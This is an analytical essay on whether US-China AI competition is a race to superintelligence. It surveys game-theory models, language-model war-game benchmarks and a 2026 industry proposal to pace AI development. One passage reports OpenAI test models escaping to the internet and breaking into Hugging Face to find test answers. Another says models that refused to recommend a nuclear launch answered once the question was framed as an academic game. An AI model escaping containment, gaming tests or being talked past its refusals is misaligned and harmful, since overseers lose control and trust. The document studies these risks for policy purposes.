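Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, judging by what it says and does in public. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. They also doubt that the United States has been racing consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. They worry that China may start to race if Americans keep saying that it already is.

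Rendall and colleagues give little space to the considerable evidence on the other side. They cite in a footnote an NBC News report of October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Anthropic notes that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that Chinese military strategists see AI as the way to catch up with and eventually surpass the American armed forces. The Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Chinese companies have also worked hard to keep up. Arbel and Tokson, who reject the idea of a race, report Anthropic's finding that three of them used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its models.

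This evidence shows that China is competing hard in AI and wants it for its army, but it does not show a state project to build superintelligence. The lack of such a project is weaker evidence against China building superintelligence than it seems, because private companies do most of the American work too, and a country whose companies chase the best models could reach superintelligence without declaring it a goal.

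A country that has chosen not to race is also hard to distinguish from one that cannot get the chips. Executives of leading Chinese AI companies have said that the chip shortage is a main constraint on their progress. If they are right, we cannot tell from China's present behaviour what it would do with more chips, or whether it would keep going if the United States stopped, which is the question in premise 2.

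### What framing does to language models

If describing a contest as a race makes people race, scenarios could help bring about the events they describe. Arbel and Tokson fear this, but nobody can test it on governments. Researchers have tested something similar on language models, though those results don't show how governments would behave.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 short stories about high-stakes decisions, each with the payoffs of one of six simple games. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. Each model played both sides. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas, 57 per cent of the trust games and 77 per cent of the games of Chicken.

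Scores in the prisoner's dilemma varied widely between models, with Claude 4.5 Opus scoring 98 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. In theory, cooperation should be easier in a trust game, but five of the 15 models scored lower there than in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2, for instance, scored 59 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 31 per cent in the trust game.

The researchers then changed how they presented the games. When they added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, though several models dropped by 15 to 30 points and four hardly changed. When they removed the story and left only the numbers, models in the prisoner's dilemma made the self-interested choice 91 per cent of the time. The incentives were the same throughout, so the difference came from the description. The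 largest improvement, 31 points, came from telling the models that a trusted mediator was recommending a move to each side.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie about them.

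At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, but no model picked one in about 650 choices. When a model threatened or used nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The deadline mattered more than any other framing. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but with one it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. Two of those games ended in all-out nuclear war, but only because the simulation randomly made some moves more extreme than the player intended. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, the result is uncomfortable for anyone who writes about a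 deadline, as Anthropic's paper does when it tells policymakers that they have only a limited time to lock in a lead.

The rules of Payne's game explain part of the aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory at the other's expense, a large enough gain ended the game, and mutual restraint earned nothing. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one crisis, neither side went beyond nuclear threats for 40 turns, but one still slowly lost territory. Models that never make concessions in such a game may simply have understood the rules, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do in a trust game.

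Models are less warlike in single decisions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 76 crises to eight models, varied the country each model was advising and repeated every question five times. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. The gap with Payne's 95 per cent is smaller than it seems, because his average game contained about 30 choices. A model with a 10 per cent chance of picking a nuclear option on each choice would pick one at least once in about 96 per cent of such games.

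In a cleaner test of framing, Jensen and colleagues kept the crises identical except for added sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when these sentences were included. But all five answers to the same question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, so a single answer is poor evidence of a model's settled tendency.

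*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models received the same nine rounds of escalating history and chose the final move. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine chose a move once the researchers presented the decision as part of an academic game.

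These experiments cannot show whether talk of a race makes presidents more aggressive, because models are not a reliable stand-in for people. In an earlier study that Payne cites, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' behavior matters more directly if officials ask them for advice. An official who mentions a deadline or a threat to the country's survival may get a more warlike recommendation than a colleague who describes the same crisis without mentioning either, and neither would know unless they compared answers.

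## Formal models of a race to superintelligence

In the basic games, the worst outcome for a state is to hold back while its rival does not. A race to superintelligence could end worse than that for both sides, because the winner might lose control of its AI. Researchers have added this possibility to the payoffs to find out when it gives a state reason to stop, and whether the state still has reason to stop if its rival continues.

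### How a shared catastrophe changes the game

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a side gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 1 for holding back alone. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if one side races and 15 per cent if both do, and that each side loses C points in a catastrophe. On average, each side then loses 0.1C if one races and 0.15C if both do.

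| With a shared catastrophe | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3, 3 | 1 − 0.1C, 4 − 0.1C |
| **We race** | 4 − 0.1C, 1 − 0.1C | 2 − 0.15C, 2 − 0.15C |

If the rival holds back, we get 4 − 0.1C by racing and 3 by holding back, so racing is better only if C is below 10. If the rival races, we get 2 − 0.15C by racing too and 1 − 0.1C by holding back, so racing is better only if C is below 20. One example from each range shows the result:

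| Our payoff | Both hold back | Only we race | Both race | Only the rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| C = 15 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | Trust game |
| C = 30 | 3 | 1 | −2.5 | −2 | Holding back is best even alone |

By the rule given earlier, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above 20/C − 1. This threshold falls quickly as C rises from 10 to 20. It is 67 per cent when C is 12, 33 per cent when it is 15 and 11 per cent when it is 18.

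The threshold of 20 depends on the extra danger from a second racer, which is 5 percentage points here. If a second racer added no danger, our restraint would not make a catastrophe less likely, and holding back alone would leave us one point worse off however large C was. Someone who is sure the rival will build a dangerous AI anyway can therefore be terrified of the result and still want to race.

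### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that later researchers have built on. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

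A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 in a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so

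s = µ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

Teams choose less safety when more of them are racing, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to lose by taking risks. When e and µ both equal 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With µ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

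| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| Five teams, e = 0.2 | 0% | 10% | 22% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak will take risks, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind will cut its safety precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but there is an exception in the middle column, where teams know only their own capability. There, the weak teams take the risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete.

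Lowering enmity improves safety the most. An enmity (e) of 0.2 means that the drop from defeat to disaster is four times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. A low e can therefore mean either that the rivals are friendly or that they consider disaster far worse than defeat, and the effect on safety is the same.

No team in this model can stop racing. Even a team that chooses full safety is still trying to build the AI first, so the results show how recklessly rivals will race but don't address whether they could agree not to race.

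### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the argument for racing and use them to argue against it. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

A decisive advantage would require a sudden jump in AI ability, because if progress were gradual, rivals would catch up or intervene in time. But a sudden jump would leave researchers little time to learn to control the system, and losing control of a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would be extremely dangerous. On this argument, the larger the advantage the technology gives its owner (premise 1), the more likely a catastrophe is and the worse it would be.

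The advantage also gives a nuclear-armed rival a reason to bomb the data centres before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see three reasons the rival might not attack. It might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then nobody would need to race against it. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or the rival might think it could win the race, which would then be too close for anyone to slow down for safety.

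Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust game and illustrate it with a payoff table. The table produces a trust game only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. Read that way, it gives each side 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Compared with racing, holding back gains a state 8 if its rival also holds back and loses it 1 if its rival races, so a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine. They infer that states could cooperate even if their means of checking compliance were far from perfect.

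But that result depends on assigning a payoff of 0 to holding back alone. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, a state that holds back alone ends up at its rival's mercy. If that outcome is valued at −71 instead, the exposure rises to 72, and the state needs to be 90 per cent sure that its rival will also hold back. A decisive advantage makes mutual restraint more attractive but also makes betrayal more frightening, and ranking the outcomes is not enough to show which effect is larger.

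Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is the better choice. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. A government that cares only about survival will therefore race. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent would reverse the choice. If China would run the same 10 per cent risk of losing control, the United States should also stop if it considered loss of control more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance.

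Their third danger is that even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people enormous power over their own country. This is a weaker reason for a government to stop, because the officials who expect to hold that power may not fear it, even if citizens do.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a formula for when the race becomes a trust game. Let winning be worth W, a catastrophe −D, and mutual restraint 0. If the chance of catastrophe is q, racing alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is less than mutual restraint when q is more than W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. How bad it is to lose does not affect the threshold, because in a two-player race nobody loses to a rival that has stopped, but it does affect how much trust the players need.

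One reader praised the post but questioned the ratio, because winning might mean using all the resources within reach for one's own values, which could be worth more than D. Someone in power who hoped superintelligence would cure ageing before they died might also see the ratio very differently from the public.

RAND, an American research organisation, published a more neutral version by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. One of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The one that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. Each can proceed at a normal pace or accelerate, and if either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c. When only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x of getting there first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

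(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust game if c is larger. For example, if coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and the slower country wins a quarter of the time, accelerating gains a country 0.25 × 8 = 2 on average. A shared cost above 2 makes restraint stable.

Because Abraham and colleagues apply the same risk penalty, c, whether one country accelerates or both do, no value of c makes it worthwhile to hold back alone. They acknowledge that a second country accelerating might add to the risk, which would change the payoffs.

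They also let the countries earn returns from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. Suppose the gain from accelerating exceeds c by 1. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a country will keep to the normal pace if doing so earns it at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50 per cent, the normal pace must earn it at least 1 more per round. An agreement that works while AGI is distant may therefore break down as AGI approaches. And if faster companies earn more in the meantime, which seems likely, these returns are another reason to race.

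### The model of Roussel and colleagues

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) argued that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition, but they set out their mathematics in full, so anyone can check it.

Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely and −C if the winner loses control. The model has five variables:

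- **Δ, the capability gap,** is how far ahead the frontrunner is.
- **W, the winner's advantage,** runs from 0, when losing is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- **C, the cost of losing control,** uses a different scale from C in the worked example. A C of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as far below total defeat as victory is above it.
- **σ, technological uncertainty,** is how much chance affects who wins.
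- **s, the safety level,** is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. At Δ = 0 this is 50 per cent. If one state races and the other pauses, the racer's odds of winning are multiplied by e^b, where b = (1 − s)/σ. With σ at 0.1, b is 1.5 and the odds are about four and a half times better.

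From this Roussel and colleagues derive the value of C at which each state switches from racing to pausing. It depends on L, the chance that the other state would win if both chose alike:

- If the rival pauses, pause when C is at least W(1 − e^(−b))L/(1 − s) − 1.
- If the rival races, pause when C is at least sW(e^b − 1)L/(1 − s) − 1.

L is 1 − P for the frontrunner and P for the laggard. The laggard therefore has to fear a catastrophe more than the frontrunner does before it will pause, because its rival is more likely to win.

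These thresholds produce four possible outcomes. In what Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, both states race and neither has reason to do anything else. In Trust, both will pause if each expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is that both pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these ranges:

| Frontrunner's lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
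|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Δ = 0) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| Small (Δ = 0.1) | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| Larger (Δ = 0.2) | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

When neither state is ahead, fear of a catastrophe makes a mutual pause possible fairly soon but takes much longer to make it certain. A larger lead removes the problem of trust, but the state that is behind may not want to stop.

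Greater uncertainty and a smaller prize both favour pausing. At a lead of 0.2, both states pause when C is above 3.6. Doubling the uncertainty, σ, to 0.2 lowers this threshold to 1.6, since cutting corners then improves a state's chances by less. Reducing the prize, W, to 0.7 instead lowers it to 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, however, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures only how unpredictable the winner is. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible would reduce both the hope of winning and the fear of catastrophe.

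### When the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races

Subversion matters most for the racing argument, because premise 2 is true of the laggard, which races whatever the frontrunner does. Take a lead of 0.2 and set C at 2. The payoffs, with the frontrunner's first, are:

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontrunner pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Frontrunner races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

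If both sides pause, the laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning. If it races while the frontrunner pauses, its chance rises to 38 per cent, but it accepts some risk of ruining everyone. As advocates of racing warn, the laggard can take advantage of the frontrunner's restraint, and the frontrunner's payoff falls from 0.88 to 0.51.

But the frontrunner would do worse still by racing in response. That would restore its 88 per cent chance of winning, but would also raise the risk of catastrophe from just under 6 per cent to 15 per cent, because whoever won would have cut corners. Its payoff would be 0.45. The United States was in a similar position over biological weapons. Soviet cheating made it worse off, but building the weapons again would not have helped. If the frontrunner puts C at 1 instead of 2, it gets 0.57 by pausing and 0.60 by racing, so it should race.

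All this depends on the model's assumption that a state that pauses can still win, even though Roussel and colleagues describe pausing as halting completely. A frontrunner that pauses has a 62 per cent chance of beating a laggard that races, which makes sense only if the frontrunner is still building, slowly and with full precautions. If it stopped while the laggard continued, the laggard would certainly win. The frontrunner would then get −0.3 instead of 0.51, so it would do much better by racing. The model therefore supports slow, careful development by the frontrunner, but gives little support for shutting its laboratories unilaterally.

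The same feature explains why the laggard refuses a moratorium. In this model, a moratorium is a slow, safe race that the frontrunner will probably win, so with W at 1 the laggard would be accepting probable defeat. The frontrunner can change this by making defeat less bad. At C = 2, the laggard will also pause if the loser is guaranteed about 0.35 instead of nothing. Even if this came out of the winner's payoff of 1, the frontrunner would get 0.61 on average, more than the 0.51 it gets when the laggard races. But the winner would have to keep its promise after superintelligence had made it strong enough to break that promise.

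### When the laggard catches up

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any time, and find that a leader's pause can end in mutual restraint. They suggest the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Each company's capability advances at a speed from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster may happen at any moment and end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β.

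Companies that start level, at the edge of safety, can race at speed 1 or keep pace with safety at speed g. Fudenberg and Koh boil the danger from racing down to one average rate of disaster and compare it with two thresholds:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), which is what both gain by speeding up together, lasting restraint cannot be an equilibrium.
- Above (1 − g)α, which is what one company gains by speeding up alone, constant racing cannot be an equilibrium.
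- In between, companies may end up doing either, depending on what they expect of each other.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because there is less to gain from moving faster than that research.

If one company is slightly ahead, then in the equilibrium with restraint it keeps pace with safety while the other races to catch up. For a while this looks exactly like Subversion, but once the two are level, the laggard also keeps pace with safety because it does not want a disaster either.

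The leader risks little by slowing down first. In an example with a disaster rate of 0.9, it gets 0.345 by racing from the start. If it slows down and its rival never does, it has to race again once they are level, and gets 0.340. If the rival also slows down after catching up, the leader gets 0.370. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the chance of the rival doing the same is above about 17 per cent. This holds for a small lead and for companies that can see each other's progress. A leader with a larger lead, or one whose rival could use a brief advantage to disarm it, would risk far more.

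Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that see a rival's work only after a delay, so a company that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds. If the disaster rate stays at 0.9 however far ahead the companies run, restraint survives a delay about seven times as long as it does at 0.6. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance was safer, because the two papers are about different kinds of knowledge. When there is no agreement, learning that a rival is close behind tempts a team to cut corners, whereas quick detection of a broken agreement removes much of the reason to break it.

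### A model without a shared catastrophe

Economists have also modelled the race without including ruin in the payoffs. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give each country a security payoff equal to its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. They call the result a prisoner's dilemma and conclude that both countries will cut safety to the minimum.

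Suppose that racing adds 2 to a country's capability. Our payoffs, compared with a world in which nobody races, are then:

| ψ | Both hold back | Only we race | Only the rival races | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | Deadlock |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | Zero-sum |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |

When ψ is 1, each country's payoff is its own capability minus its rival's, so the two payoffs add up to zero, as in the earlier zero-sum table. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1, meaning each country minds its rival's gains more than it enjoys its own.

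Whatever ψ is, racing adds 2 to our payoff, because holding back does not change the rival's capability. In the worked example, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if one side races and 15 per cent if both do. If the rival holds back, our racing adds an expected loss of 0.1C, so we should race only if C is below 20. If the rival races, our racing adds only 0.05C, so we should race only if C is below 40. Between 20 and 40 the two sides are therefore in a trust game, and above 40 we should hold back even if the rival races. Neither threshold depends on ψ, so two bitter rivals could both prefer to stop even if their contest for power is itself zero-sum.

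Catalini and colleagues recognize the danger of losing control of AI. They argue that governments give it little weight because it lies in the future, whereas defeat by a rival is immediate. This may well be true of many governments, but then the race results from their priorities and could end if those changed.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the competition between the United States and China. In a game played once, mutual cooperation gave the most economic growth, but sabotage was each country's dominant strategy. Adding new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes made the competition worse. Only adding growing shared risks, such as misuse or AI with the wrong aims, created conditions in which the two might cooperate.

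### How far to trust the results

Nobody has measured C or the value of winning a race to superintelligence, so the models' conclusions depend on what researchers assume. Restraint is rational if C is set high enough, while racing is rational if C is left out. The models help identify which assumption determines the result, but they cannot be used to estimate its value.

The 15 per cent risk is also a judgement, which Roussel and colleagues based on surveys. Typical estimates of the risk of human extinction in those surveys were around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to a disaster of similar size. If the risk from racing were 5 per cent, a laggard facing a lead of 0.2 would pause only if C were at least 5.9, instead of 3.6. Roussel and colleagues also assume that a state that pauses runs no risk, although nobody knows whether any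 amount of caution would make superintelligence safe.

Governments act on the risk they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are shifting in favour of restraint. They cite a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, a poll that year in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, and a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain. These examples show growing concern, but a government gives up far less by setting up a safety institute than by forgoing a chance of supremacy.

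Most of this evidence also comes from the West, and a change of mind on one side is not enough. In the worked example, suppose that we put C at 25 and our rival puts it at 5. We will hold back whatever the rival does, and the rival will race whatever we do. This is Subversion again, but between evenly matched states that differ only in what they believe. Roussel and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both assume that the two states have the same view of the danger, so they miss this case. The evidence about China is thin. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in a speech, but its author does not know what to make of it. People who want mutual restraint therefore have to persuade both governments, and persuading only one may be worse than persuading neither.

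The last simplification is the number of players. If each rival independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that nobody else is racing is 80 per cent with one rival but only 41 per cent with four. Several American and Chinese companies are trying to build the most capable AI, each with its own investors and view of the risk. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that countries guide what their companies do. Roussel and colleagues point out that a government is not a single player either, since an American president also has to think about the next election. A government that can bind its own companies has fewer players to trust, but it still has to reach an agreement with its rival.

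## The September 2026 proposal to slow AI development

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing AI development. Their joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), said that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The companies could not simply slow down on their own, it said, because every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

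The signatories did not ask anyone to use those tools yet, and they disagreed about whether anyone should. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. OpenAI replied that progress might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed and published his own plan less than seven weeks later.

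### Amodei's three steps

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an accident at OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of such models could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

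He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. Slowing down then would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he thought that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

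1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators much the same access as its employees, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it describes. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without help from governments.
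3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei did not want companies to stop training models, and he expected little from a worldwide limit on progress because a country could gain so much by breaking it. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he thought any agreement with China would need either strong verification or terms narrow enough that cheating could not bring an existential military advantage. The easiest agreement would ban particular uses of AI, such as help with biological weapons. More ambitious ones would require tests before release, create a global standards body or limit how fast AI could improve itself. This approach matches Jervis's advice to break a large bargain into small ones.

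The second step is the difficult one for the racing argument. The restraint would be mutual among American companies but unilateral towards China, whose companies would have promised nothing. Amodei therefore set a limit. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises it as a rule that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their companies' lead over Chinese ones, or Chinese projects could pull ahead.

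Amodei also wanted to widen the lead. He asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making machines from China, stop smuggling, close off remote access to foreign data centres, and prevent the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models. Anthropic had already asked for much of this when it published its scenarios for 2028.

### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead, meaning that its rival will need 12 months to reach the leader's current level. If the leader halves its speed and the rival does not, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 24 months. In that time the leader makes the progress that would normally take it 12 months, so it has 12 extra months for safety work.

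More generally, let L be the lead in months and f the leader's speed as a fraction of its normal speed. The lead lasts L/(1 − f) months. In each of those months the leader falls 1 − f behind its normal schedule, so the total extra time is

(1 − f) × L/(1 − f) = L

The fraction cancels out, and the extra time equals the lead however gently or sharply the leader brakes:

| Leader's speed | Lead runs out after | Normal progress made by then | Extra time |
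|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 48 months | 36 months | 12 months |
| Half | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Zero | 12 months | None | 12 months |

So Amodei's limit is more than a political compromise. A country that is 12 months ahead can slow down by a total of only 12 months without losing its lead, unless something slows its rival as well. It can choose when to use that time. If dangerous models are 12 months of normal progress away, a leader that halves its speed will take 24 months to reach them and use up its whole lead. At three quarters of its normal speed, it would reach them after 16 months, gaining only four extra months but staying eight months ahead.

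All of this assumes that progress is steady, that the leader knows how far ahead it is and can return to full speed when it wants, and that the rival keeps to the leader's old speed whatever the leader does. If the leader halves its speed, changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| What changes | Lead runs out after | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months | 12 months |
| The lead is really 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
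| A chip shortage holds the rival to three quarters of the leader's old speed | 48 months | 24 months |
| Half of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader | 48 months | 24 months |
| The rival automates its research and doubles its speed | 8 months | 4 months |

A rival that learns by copying the leader's models has less to learn when the leader slows down. A few days before Amodei's essay, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and distillation a common practice. If the agencies are right, a slowdown would be safer than the basic calculation suggests, because copying can bring a rival close to the leader but not past it. American officials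 who believe that Chinese companies depend on copying therefore have less reason to fear being overtaken if American companies slow down.

They do not depend on it entirely. Kumari cites reports that Chinese companies have found their own ways to get more out of scarce computing power. The last row of the table is a serious problem for Amodei, because he worries most about AI that speeds up AI research. If American companies limited this and Chinese companies did not, the Chinese companies could move faster than the American ones ever had, and a year's lead would be gone in a few months.

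Estimates of the lead also vary. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, President Trump said the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Kumari cites a report in Fortune that put American companies only months ahead, and by some measures Chinese models are already as capable. Amodei wanted an extra year or two. The United States could take the first of those years without China's help and not fall behind if Trump is right, but not if the lead is six months. A cautious government would also keep some of its lead in reserve, because it might not learn that it had overestimated the lead until its rival overtook it.

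Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The claim about commercial advantage is plausible, because if all American companies slow down together, none of them loses ground to another. But a slowdown by democracies alone would gain time by giving up the lead. The United States could slow down and still keep its lead only if China slowed down too, either because it had agreed to or because it could not get the chips.

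### Objections in Washington

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, but the government did not. On 14 September, the day Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", he blamed fears about AI on "very negative forces", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. He also called demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. On 23 September, hours before Xi was due in the country, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, Cameron Stanley, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (MeriTalk).

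Stanley's phrase is a poor description of Amodei's plan. A country that disarms gives up weapons, whereas under this plan the United States would keep all its models, go on training better ones and try to deny China the chips to do the same. It would also end the slowdown before China could pull ahead. But the objection is partly right. In the second step, American companies would hold back without a matching promise from China, which would use up an advantage that Trump wanted to keep. He said after the summit, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Someone who values the lead for its own sake will not want to exchange it for safety research, however carefully the exchange is managed.

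The military might lose less from a slower pace than Stanley suggested. He was proud that up to two million people a week were using the Pentagon's AI platform, compared with perhaps 80,000 using AI in the whole department before it existed. Much of that gain came from giving people access to AI they had not used before, and the Pentagon could keep doing this while companies took longer over the next generation of models. The military would lose more in fields such as cyberattack, where a slightly better model may find flaws that the previous one missed.

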